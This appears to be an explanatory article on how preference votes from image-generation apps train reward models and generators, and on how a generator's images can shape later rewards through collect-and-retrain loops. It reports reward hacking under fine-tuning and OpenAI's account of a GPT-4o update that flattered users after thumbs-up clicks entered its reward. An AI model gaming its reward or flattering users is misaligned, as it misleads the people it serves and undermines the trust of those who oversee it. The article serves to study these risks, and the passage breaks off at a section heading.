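# User preference data from image-generation apps and its effect on later rewards

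## How image generators are trained on people's choices

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Apps that offer one often show the user two images for a prompt and ask them to click the better one. Developers save the clicks and train on them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million such votes from users of Arena, a public comparison site. The users had voted over nearly fourteen months on images from more than 100 generators.

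Training on the votes changes what the next generator produces, and people then vote on those images too. So an image shown to a user today can affect the scores that a later generator trains on. Whether training ever favours an image *because* of such an effect depends on exactly how developers use clicks to change a model.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it bit by bit. In flow matching, a training program takes a real picture $x_0$, draws a pattern of random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

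$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture of picture and noise is the clean picture, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. A neural network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction, running the network at each step.

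Fine-tuning is further training of a working network with a different goal. It changes the directions the network predicts, so the same starting noise leads to a different picture. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a public model, using 32 noise patterns per prompt. On prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, the original model already got nearly every prompt right at least once in 32 attempts. One image from the fine-tuned model was about as likely to be right as the best of 4 to 10 from the original, so fine-tuning had mostly made existing successes more common. On prompts about spatial relations ("a cup left of an umbrella"), however, the share of correct images rose from 16% to 94%, and the fine-tuned model solved all 31 prompts that the original had failed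 in all 32 attempts. The reward came from an automatic object detector, not human votes, but developers also use the same training algorithm with human preferences.

### From clicks to scores

One click yields a pairwise comparison: a prompt, two images, and a record of which one the person chose. A training program needs something more general, because nobody has voted on the images that the generator will make tomorrow. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each image $x$ has a score $r(c,x)$ for the prompt $c$, and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

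$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two images have the same score, a person is predicted to be equally likely to pick either one. If the scores differ by 1, the predicted chance of picking the higher-scoring image is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3.

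*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's preferences can run in a circle, with image A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The formula gives each image one score, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a score. For each recorded choice, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $r$ is the model's score. If the model scores the chosen image 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 and the correction is small. If it scores the chosen image 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as large. Ban and colleagues built their reward model by adding a single output layer to Qwen3.6-27B, which reads both text and images, and training it in one pass through the 5 million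 votes.

Developers can also train reward models on ratings of single images. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, compared a reward model trained on pairs with one trained on ratings from 1 to 5, and found that the ratings led to generators that made better-looking images. Their explanation is that a rating records how good an image is, while a pair records only which image is better. The evidence is a set of sample images, and the annotators followed different instructions for the two datasets, so we can't conclude much about pairs in general. With either kind of data, the trained reward model takes a prompt and an image and outputs a number.

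### Optimizing the generator against the scores

Once there is a reward model, the generator can be trained by reinforcement learning. It makes images, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator toward images that score well. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) is the founding work for diffusion models and introduced a method called DDPO. Another group developed a similar method, DPOK, at about the same time.

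DDPO treats each denoising step as a decision. The situation at each decision consists of the prompt, the step number and the half-finished image, and the decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the finished picture. Then the episode ends, an episode being the stretch of decisions over which the algorithm adds up rewards. In its simplest form, the update to the network's weights $\theta$ follows

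$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(c, x_0)\right]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. Every step in the sum carries the same final score. A step near the beginning, which may settle where the horizon goes, gets its credit from a picture that exists only dozens of steps later. (People voted on finished pictures, so a reward model has little to go on while the image is still mostly noise.) The algorithm is therefore quite capable of crediting a decision for delayed consequences, provided they arrive before the episode ends.

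Each training episode begins with fresh noise and a prompt from a list, neither of which depends on the previous image. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same arrangement for language models, where an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes what comes next, as when a thermostat switches on the heater and then measures a warmer room. Training for image generators instead uses a *per-image reward*, which scores one finished image and takes no account of anything that happens afterwards.

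Methods from 2025 and 2026 keep this structure but change the calculation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that makes a group of images for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four images score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the best gets +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the middle two zero. The update makes the steps that produced the best image more probable and those that produced the worst less probable. A flow model normally has no randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds some at each step during training to give the algorithm alternatives to compare. DanceGRPO uses the same group comparison. DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished images and pulls the network's predictions toward the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones, so it doesn't need the chain of steps.

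Researchers have used these methods on large models. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a variant of the group method. Ban and colleagues applied DiffusionNFT to the generators FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, adding automatic checks on how well each image followed its prompt. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, that means the newly trained version would win about 60% of comparisons with the original.

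### The penalty for straying

A reward model only approximates what people like, and it is most reliable on images similar to those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning moves the generator away from such images. When Ban and colleagues optimized FLUX.2-dev against their own reward model alone, the score kept rising while the real quality of the images levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore, an older public reward model trained on the choices of app users. The team saw faults in such runs that included garbled text no one had asked for and photorealistic images in response to prompts for cartoons. *HPSv3++* (2026) documents a related failure in HPSv3, a widely used reward model. As training went on and the images became more alike, the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group shrank from 1.07 to 0.82, which made the scores less useful for telling good images from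 bad.

The standard remedy is to charge the generator for its distance from the model it started as:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their outputs are. A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the starting model. For flow models, the penalty is the squared difference between the directions that the two networks predict. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: it discourages reward hacking, where bad images get high scores, and it limits how much the model forgets. Liu and colleagues found that without the penalty, training on PickScore kept image quality but collapsed variety, so different starting noise produced much the same picture.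 With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same reward but took longer.

The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so it also preserves that model's quirks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws "a purple bear" as a toy. In Zhang and Liu's tests, the version trained with the penalty kept drawing toys, while the version trained without it drew the animal that the automatic judge rewarded. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) periodically replaces the starting model with the current one, which lets the generator change more in total than any single penalty would allow.

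### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The generator that best solves the penalized problem above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, it is the starting model with high-scoring images made more likely, and $Z(c)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for the score gives $r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(c)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the generator and the recorded choices and no reward model:

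$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{\text{chosen}} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{chosen}} \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{\text{rejected}} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{rejected}} \mid c)}\right)$$

A diffusion model cannot easily compute the probability of a whole image. Diffusion-DPO avoids this calculation by adding noise to both the chosen and the rejected image and measuring how well the network removes it. Training makes the network improve on the starting model more when denoising the chosen image than when denoising the rejected one. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists Diffusion-DPO and D3PO among the founding methods. Among newer variants, the method of Hu and colleagues drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, and *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO to fast generators that need only a few steps.

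DPO is simpler and steadier than reinforcement learning, which takes more compute because every update needs fresh images from the current model (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). But those images also let the generator get feedback on its current mistakes. Some developers use both methods. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images per prompt, and the team ran DPO on those picks at large scale, then did a smaller round of group-based reinforcement learning.

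### The starting argument

All this suggests a short argument that a generator trained in the usual way gets no credit for influencing later rewards:

1. The reward for an image depends only on the prompt and on that image, and the episode ends when the image is finished.
2. The developer freezes the reward model before the run and leaves it alone until the run is over.
3. Therefore no update during the run credits an image for what it does later.

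The first premise needs a small correction, because in Flow-GRPO the size of an update also depends on the scores of the other images in the group. The conclusion still holds, since those images belong to the same batch and the program scores all of them before anyone outside could react to one.

*HPSv3++* reviews the main methods from DDPO to Flow-GRPO and finds that they all rely on a frozen reward model. One of them, Diffusion-DPO, strictly speaking has no reward model, but its fixed set of recorded choices plays the same role. Freezing the reward model is a convention that the field did not start with. Lambert recounts that in the 2017 experiments that launched learning from human preferences, the reward predictor kept training on new comparisons while the agent learned to maximize the predictor's output.

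Developers also update the reward model between runs. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese-English generator, describes how its team optimized the generator against the existing reward model, had annotators judge the improved generator's images, trained a new reward model on those judgments, and repeated the sequence several times. The team preferred this to updating the reward model during a run because it was more stable and easier to control. A *collect-and-retrain cycle* is one such round of showing images, recording choices, and training a new reward model or generator on those choices.

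Seedream used annotators as judges, but members of the public can also judge a generator's images through an app. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on votes from Arena, used it to fine-tune generators, and put those generators on the same site, where users voted on the new images. Any reward model trained on later Arena votes will learn partly from images that this one helped shape.

When a developer rebuilds the reward model from users' reactions to earlier images, both premises still hold within each run. But the second premise covers only that run, and the scores in the next run depend on which images the current generator showed people and how they reacted. This leaves open whether the argument still holds across repeated runs.

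## What generation apps collect from their users

One training run can influence the next through an app only if the app records users' choices and somebody trains on them. Pick-a-Pic, a research web app, has the most complete public record. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pick-a-Pic* how they ran the app and published its data, which developers still use.

### Inside Pick-a-Pic

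A user types a prompt and sees two images, then clicks the one they prefer or declares a tie. After a click, the app keeps the chosen image and generates a new one to replace the other. This continues until the user edits or clears the prompt.

Suppose someone picks image A over image B, picks C over A, then sees C next to D. The app has recorded that the user preferred A to B and C to A, but the user never saw B next to C. If the user had picked B at the start, C would have appeared next to B instead. Each choice therefore affects which pairs the app shows next.

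The effect can be large. If all the images for a prompt come from one generator and the user judges them consistently, the image still on screen after $k$ images is the best of the $k$. The next image then beats it with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is 1 in 2 at the first choice, 1 in 3 at the second and 1 in 15 at the fourteenth. Real users are less consistent and the app mixed several generators, so the true rates will have differed, but the recorded pairs are clearly not random.

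This rule doesn't have to distort the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the choice between the two images on screen. If it were exactly right, a reward model could learn correct scores from lopsided pairs, given enough of them. The rule mostly affects how much evidence there is about each image. There is a lot about the few that users kept, but often only a single loss for each of the others. Clicks also stop affecting which images appear once the user moves to a new prompt, because the generators behind the app didn't learn from them.

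The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, several variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The app also varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Among Stable Diffusion XL images, they usually preferred those made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3.

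Higher guidance tends to produce more vivid pictures, and Kirstain and colleagues suspect that this is why people like them. In a separate test, they had people rank images from nine combinations of generator and guidance scale. They also ranked the combinations by FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real photographs. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.90. So training a generator on people's choices can make its images look less like photographs.

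By the time of the paper, the app had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users across 66,798 prompts, or about 15 per prompt and 150 per user. The paper's experiments used an earlier, filtered copy of the data with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, as well as 500 validation examples and 500 test examples. The team later released a second version with more than a million examples.

Before choosing this design, the team tried showing four images at once, and showing two without allowing ties. Showing two images and allowing ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. The team found its users through social media and required a Gmail or Discord login. It banned people who made pornographic or similar images, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged pairs unreasonably fast. It also blocked prompts that contained certain phrases, and limited each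 user to 1,000 interactions at first, raising the limit from time to time. All users agreed to have their data published.

Kirstain and colleagues stress that their raters wanted the images. Pick-a-Pic users wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they had in mind, while a paid annotator has to guess what someone else meant. But all the choices in the dataset came from a few thousand people who answered posts about image generators on Reddit or Discord, and they are not a random sample of any larger population.

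### PickScore

PickScore is the reward model that the team trained on these choices. It started as CLIP-H, a network that matches pictures with captions by turning each into a list of numbers. The score of image $x$ for prompt $c$ is

$$s(c,x) = T \; E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)$$

where $E_{\text{txt}}(c)$ and $E_{\text{img}}(x)$ are the two lists and $T$ is a scaling factor that the network also learns. Training lowers this loss:

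$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{e^{s(c,x_i)}}{e^{s(c,x_1)}+e^{s(c,x_2)}}$$

Here $p$ is the user's answer, written as (1, 0) for the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. When the user made a clear choice, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The treatment of ties is new. For a tie, the loss is zero if the two scores are equal and about 0.12 if they differ by 1, so training pulls the scores together.

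A user who stayed on one prompt for a long time could produce dozens of nearly identical examples. To keep such prompts from dominating, the team weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 processors. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, slightly less than one pass through the data.

On the 500 test comparisons, PickScore predicted users' answers with 70.5% accuracy. A prediction earned a full point if it matched the user's answer, and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8%, and human annotators scored 68.0%. Two other reward models from the same period, HPS and ImageReward, scored 66.7% and 61.1%.

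The paper calls PickScore's result superhuman, but the human annotators were friends and colleagues of the team, guessing a stranger's choice without knowing what that person wanted. PickScore's lead of 2.5 points amounts to only about a dozen of the 500 comparisons. The low human score is perhaps more interesting, since it suggests that much of what decides a click isn't visible in the prompt and the two images.

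The team also noticed that PickScore often chose better-looking images than plain CLIP-H did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt. In another test, each model selected its highest-scoring image from 100 candidates per prompt, and PickScore's selection had a higher automatic beauty score than CLIP-H's for 68.5% of the prompts. Human annotators preferred PickScore's selections to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time, so they apparently accepted some loss of faithfulness in exchange for better looks. But a generator trained on PickScore gets a higher reward for favouring looks over faithfulness on every prompt, including those where the user needed an accurate picture.

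### Why a frozen dataset doesn't close a loop

Researchers still train models on Pick-a-Pic. Lee and colleagues (2026) used the training portion of its second version to fine-tune two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-DMD2. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first version to model individual users' tastes. Images that Dreamlike Photoreal generated for users in 2023 can therefore still affect what generators produce in 2026.

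That is influence on later training, and it runs only one way. Nothing that the newly trained SDXL-Turbo draws gets back into the dataset. Write $D_0$ for the published choices and $\pi_k$ for the $k$-th generator that someone trains. With a frozen dataset,

$$\pi_k = \text{Train}(D_0) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

whereas with repeated collection,

$$D_{k+1} = \text{Collect}(\pi_k), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \text{Train}(D_{k+1}).$$

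In the first case, many laboratories can train on $D_0$ in turn without changing the data for the next, whereas in the second, each generator helps produce the data used to train its successor.

A fixed dataset can still cause a milder kind of circularity. Lee and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, then measured success partly with PickScore, which was trained on choices from the same app. A bias shared by both sets of choices, such as a taste for vivid pictures, would raise the measured result. They also used a separate beauty score and asked people to rate images for 80 prompts. This circularity affects the test and doesn't involve new images.

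Pick-a-Pic could have created a feedback loop. Kirstain and colleagues planned to keep publishing new revisions of the dataset, and they invited other researchers to add their own generators to the app. If a team had trained a generator on Pick-a-Pic data, added it to the app and then retrained on users' newer choices, the generator's images would have influenced the training of its successor. A company that runs both the app and the training can do this on its own.

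### Midjourney's rating rounds

Midjourney sells subscriptions to its image generator. Before each major release, it holds what it calls rating parties, where it asks users to help train the next version. Buntworthy (2023), a user, posted favourites from the version 5 party in March 2023, while it was running in a channel on the chat platform Discord.

For version 6, Midjourney invited paying members to compare pairs of images on a web page, according to the invitation reprinted by the technology site Geeky Gadgets. Members picked the image they found more beautiful or pressed a key to skip the pair. The prompts were a random sample of those the community had written. Midjourney warned that the images did not represent the coming model and were deliberately plain or even bad, to help the system learn what people wanted from the new version.

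Midjourney used the same instructions for version 7 in *V7 Rating Party!*, this time over three rounds. It described the first round as labelling "junk". It said the second shifted the emphasis from learning what is bad to learning what is good. The third showed pairs in strongly different styles, to calibrate the system that adapts images to individual users. Midjourney also asked members to fill in a demographic survey. Its post for that round says the survey helps balance the model's default look across the kinds of people in the community.

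Midjourney ran four rating rounds for version 8. The first (*V8 Rating Party!*) again started with plain and bad images. The second lasted one day and used only prompts that ask for written text in the picture, such as a sign or a label. It was meant to improve typography before release, but *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* still told members to choose the more beautiful image, so an attractive poster with a misspelled word could win. The third round (*V8 Rating Party*) focused on what is good. The final round, described in another *V8 Rating Party* post, calibrated personalization and stayed open until the launch.

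Midjourney changed its rating instructions for its first video model. *Video rating party! Round 1* asked members to pick the clip they liked most that also seemed "reasonably accurate", and told them not to pick badly broken videos just because they were funny, presumably because people had been doing that or Midjourney expected them to. A click means something different under each set of instructions, but a reward model trained on the clicks is given only which item won.

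In these rounds, Midjourney's staff choose the images for how informative they will be, whereas in Pick-a-Pic the user's prompt and earlier clicks determined the next pair. This weakens one way a generator could affect later rewards, because the pool needn't consist of images that the current public model made for users. Some generator still has to make the images, though. Midjourney described the version 6 images as more coherent than version 5's, which suggests that an unfinished version 6 made them.

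### Rating the model that is already out

Midjourney also asks users to rate the images its current model makes for their ordinary requests. It released an early version 8 on March 17, 2026, and told users in *V8 Alpha* that the best way to help improve the model was to rate their own V8 images. They could click "I like this image" or "I don't like this image" under each one.

Midjourney's *High-res rating* later asked users to compare images at full 2K resolution, which no earlier round had covered, to tune versions 8.1 and 8.2. After 8.1 launched, *V8.1 Updates* reported that the rating data was helping to improve 8.2 and pointed users to a new set of images to rank. When the new model came out, *Version 8.2* thanked users for the ratings that had made it possible.

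As far as outsiders can observe, this is a collect-and-retrain cycle in a commercial product. Midjourney mentions tuning the model but doesn't explain in these posts whether it trains a reward model, runs DPO on the pairs or uses the ratings to select training pictures. It also doesn't separate the effect of ratings given to V8 users' own images from that of ratings given to images staff selected. We can say that users' choices changed later generators, but we can't trace the change through a particular reward model.

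Midjourney's release cycles have become shorter. Its *Version* page dates version 6 to December 20, 2023 and version 7 to April 3, 2025, more than fifteen months later. An early release of version 8 followed eleven and a half months after that. Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026) dates version 8.1 to April 30, 2026 and version 8.2 to July 24, twelve weeks later. Point releases change less than major versions, but each one gives users a chance to react to images that earlier ratings helped shape.

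In spring 2025, as Midjourney prepared to make version 7 the default, some users still missed the colours and textures of older versions. The company ran another ranking round, *Rank images from all time!*, which invited users to compare images from every version, in the hope of getting some of the old look into new models. This round collected new judgments of old images, whereas the images and judgments in Pick-a-Pic do not change. The difference matters if raters' tastes change over time, because only new judgments reflect what people like now.

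### Personalization profiles

A Midjourney user can also build a personalization profile, a record of the user's choices that changes the images they get. According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, the help page for version 6, the user ranks pairs of images on the website and then adds a short command to a prompt to get images closer to the kind they chose before. A setting from 0 to 1,000 controls the strength of this effect. Each profile has a code that other people can use to apply that user's preferences to their own images.

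Midjourney's personalization feature initially required at least 200 ratings or likes, as The Decoder reported in *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. A later redesign lowered the minimum, which Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* puts at 40 ratings. *Profiles and Moodboards* also says that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and still improves at 2,000.

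These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't define "stable". Research on Pick-a-Pic makes the low minimum believable. Bai and colleagues had a vision-language model label 50,000 images with about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood. They compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions and trained a network, $s(c,x)$, to score any image on each dimension. The reward for user $u$ is then a weighted sum,

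$$r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u^\top s(c,x),$$

where $\lambda_u$ is a list of 50 weights fitted to that user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. To cope with users who have made few choices, the method splits the weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations.

The team tested this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding out 50 choices from each. For users with 31 to 60 choices to learn from, the method predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.3% for a version that used the same weights for everybody. So a few dozen choices can reveal a fair amount about how one person's taste differs from the average. The team also used the personal scores to search for better starting noise, without changing the generator, and the resulting images beat ordinary ones 63% of the time. Midjourney may use an entirely different method.

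Some versions of Midjourney also require users to build a profile by rating images. Version 7 was the first to have personalization on by default, and users had to unlock it before they could generate anything. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* said this would take about five minutes. The Decoder reported that users had to choose between images in 200 random pairs, and that the system did not consider the prompts behind them. At that pace, users spend about a second and a half on each pair, so their choices must mostly reflect first impressions. Version 8.1 also requires a profile, according to Midjourney.

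More recently the company replaced the one-against-one pairs with a list of images that users scroll through and click. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* says this is faster and more accurate, and spares people the anxiety of direct comparisons. The new format may also change the data, because users may scroll past an image in a long list without really looking at it, whereas the rejected image in a forced pair definitely lost to another.

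An old profile keeps working when a new model is released. Version 8 accepted profiles from version 7, and Midjourney's *Using the Website* lists the main version 7 profile as compatible with 8.2. A user's choice from April 2025 can therefore affect their images on a newer generator more than a year later.

A profile can change much faster than a shared model because it updates with additional ratings, not with each release. This creates a separate feedback loop for each user. It isn't clear whether Midjourney also trains its shared model on profile ratings. If it does, requiring new users to unlock a profile means they all contribute to the next model.

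### Other apps and public arenas

HPS, a reward model compared with PickScore in the 2023 test, was also trained on choices made by people using a generator for their own purposes. Its developers scraped about 25,000 choices, covering about 100,000 images, from the Discord server of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Kirstain and colleagues note that these choices may reflect the taste of that particular community. The choices in the larger second version of the HPS dataset came from hired annotators instead.

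Public arenas collect votes from visitors who want to compare generators. Ban and colleagues trained generators with votes from Arena, and those generators then went back to the same site. This comes closest to a publicly documented feedback loop. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a similar arena for images. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes how that arena's votes feed a leaderboard. Anyone who has voted at least 30 times also gets a personal version. A leaderboard can affect which generators people use even if no one trains on the votes.

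Large developers also use paid raters, as ByteDance did in its repeated rounds for Seedream 2.0. These rounds create the same feedback loop as an app, but the company can give raters written criteria and check their work. Unlike app users, the raters don't keep using the product for months.

OpenAI has described a case, involving text rather than images, in which product feedback entered a reward. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Tests with a small group of users had looked good, but the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which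 had been holding flattery in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't isolate how much the clicks contributed. People's existing fondness for agreement would be enough to explain the clicks' effect, whether or not earlier answers had changed what users liked.

The sources of feedback differ mainly in whether the rated outputs come from a model that the same feedback later helps to change:

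| Source | Who rates | Whose outputs | How often | Documented reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | App users, on their own prompts | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants | Continuous at first; researchers now reuse fixed releases | Trained PickScore and, later, other generators |
| First HPS dataset | Users of Stability AI's Discord server | Images posted on that server | One collection | Trained HPS |
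| Arena | Site visitors | More than 100 generators, later including some trained on Arena votes | Continuous | Trained a reward model for fine-tuning generators |
| Seedream 2.0 | Annotators | The latest Seedream generator | Several rounds | Trained a new reward model each round |
| Midjourney rating rounds | Midjourney users | Images that staff select | Before each of versions 5 to 8, with further rounds for 8.1 and 8.2 | Improves the next version, by an unstated method |
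| Ratings of own V8 images | The user who made the image | Midjourney's current model | Continuous | Midjourney asked for them to improve version 8 |
| Midjourney profiles | Each user | A pool that Midjourney supplies | At any time; required for versions 7 and 8.1 | Changes that user's images; use in shared training unclear |
| ChatGPT thumbs (text) | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT's answers | Continuous | Added to the reward for the April 2025 update |

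## How an image shown today can change a later reward

An image can affect later rewards in four ways. It is one of the images users compare, it may change what they like, it may influence whether they keep using the app, and it gives them an idea of what to ask for next. A developer can block some of these effects without changing the others. The effect on taste is the hardest to establish because it depends on how people react to seeing many similar pictures.

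### Two kinds of change in the data

In preference data, the input $x$ is the prompt, the two images and the person judging them, and the answer $y$ is that person's choice. *Covariate shift* is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, such as when users start asking for logos instead of landscapes. *Concept shift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the mix of answers to the same input, such as when a user looks again at two images from last year and now prefers the one they rejected before.

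Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, apply both ideas to news recommendation systems. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which changes $P(x)$. Reading a false story can make a person more inclined to believe it later, which changes $P(y \mid x)$. The paper calls either change *auto-induced distributional shift* when the system's own outputs cause it. Its counterexample is a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, where the weather causes the shift. Similarly, a popular film could lead an app's users to prefer muted colours, which would change later rewards even though the generator didn't cause the change.

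Most reward models don't take the person judging the image as an input. PickScore, for example, receives only a prompt and an image, so it can't distinguish a change in the user base from a change in users' tastes. Suppose that 60 of an app's 100 users like vivid pictures and choose the vivid image in some pair 80% of the time, while the other 40 choose it 30% of the time. Together they choose it 60% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score gap of 0.41. If 20 people from the second group then cancel their subscriptions, the share rises to 67.5% and the gap to 0.73, although nobody's taste has changed. This is covariate shift in the full data, but it becomes concept shift in the data the reward model gets, which leave out the user.

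### Which images users compare

The generator makes many of the images that users judge, so it partly determines which kinds of images the next reward model has preference data for and where its scores are extrapolations.

If two kinds of image are about equally popular and users have compared them $n$ times, the standard error of the estimated score gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.1 with 400 votes, but 1 with only 4 votes, and an error of that size could turn an even match into a predicted 73% win for one side. A real reward model does better because it also learns from comparisons of similar images, but that helps least with images unlike any that users have compared.

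This is covariate shift, because the images people compare change while their judgments stay the same. The shift changes a later reward only if the reward model makes mistakes on images that users rarely compared, and it matters in practice only if those mistakes affect what the next generator makes. Both conditions are easy to meet because fine-tuning moves generators away from familiar images.

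An app that collects votes only on its current generator's images will tend to correct a reward model's overrating of a style, but not its underrating. If the reward model overrates a style, the next generator makes more images in that style, users vote them down, and the following reward model learns from those votes. If it underrates a style, the generator makes fewer such images, so users rarely get the chance to disagree.

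Automatic scores and human judgments of images can diverge as the images change. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, compared faces from 27 image generators with photographs of real people. They scored the faces with networks trained to predict how attractive people find a photographed face, and had 550 US adults rate a sample of 1,374 faces. On the automatic scores, Midjourney's lead over photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8. In the human ratings, it grew from 0.97 points to 1.62 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that scorers trained on photographs may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing. They didn't test this explanation, and their scorers were not reward models for a generator, but a reward model that nobody updates could fail in the same way.

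Low scores for unusual pictures are harder to interpret. *Position* (2025), a paper on how reward models narrow artistic style, reports that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images get 10 to 15. Perhaps HPSv3 had too few comparisons involving pictures like Munch's, or perhaps the people whose choices it learned from would have picked the polished image. We can't tell which from the score alone, and collecting more votes on such pictures would fix only the first problem.

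Through this route, an image shown today can change a later reward after one cycle of collecting preferences and retraining. At Midjourney, that could be as little as the twelve weeks between versions 8.1 and 8.2. Midjourney's rounds of deliberately plain or bad images weaken this effect, but someone who has used the current model for months still judges those images with the same taste as any others.

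### Who keeps rating

People who leave an app stop voting in it. Midjourney invited paying members to its version 6 rating round, so anyone who had cancelled because they disliked version 5 was not among the raters. The app also gains users when people post their pictures elsewhere and attract others who like the look.

Departures can change later rewards only if the images affect who leaves and the people who leave have different tastes from those who stay. If most users cancel because of the price or because they have finished a project, the average taste may hardly change. When both conditions hold, the effect could show up within a billing period or two, and it can be large because each departure removes all of a person's future votes.

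The users who stay with a product are not necessarily those who like it best. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials in which 3,534 people used chat models that sought a personal relationship with them to varying degrees. Over four weeks, how much people wanted to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed it. The trials studied conversations, not image generation, but if something similar happens with images, a loyal user's votes won't necessarily favour the current model's style.

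Midjourney's demographic survey could reduce this problem, but it can't recover the tastes of people who have left the app, and those people may differ from remaining users of the same age and country. Recruiting raters from outside the app would help more.

### What users learn to ask for

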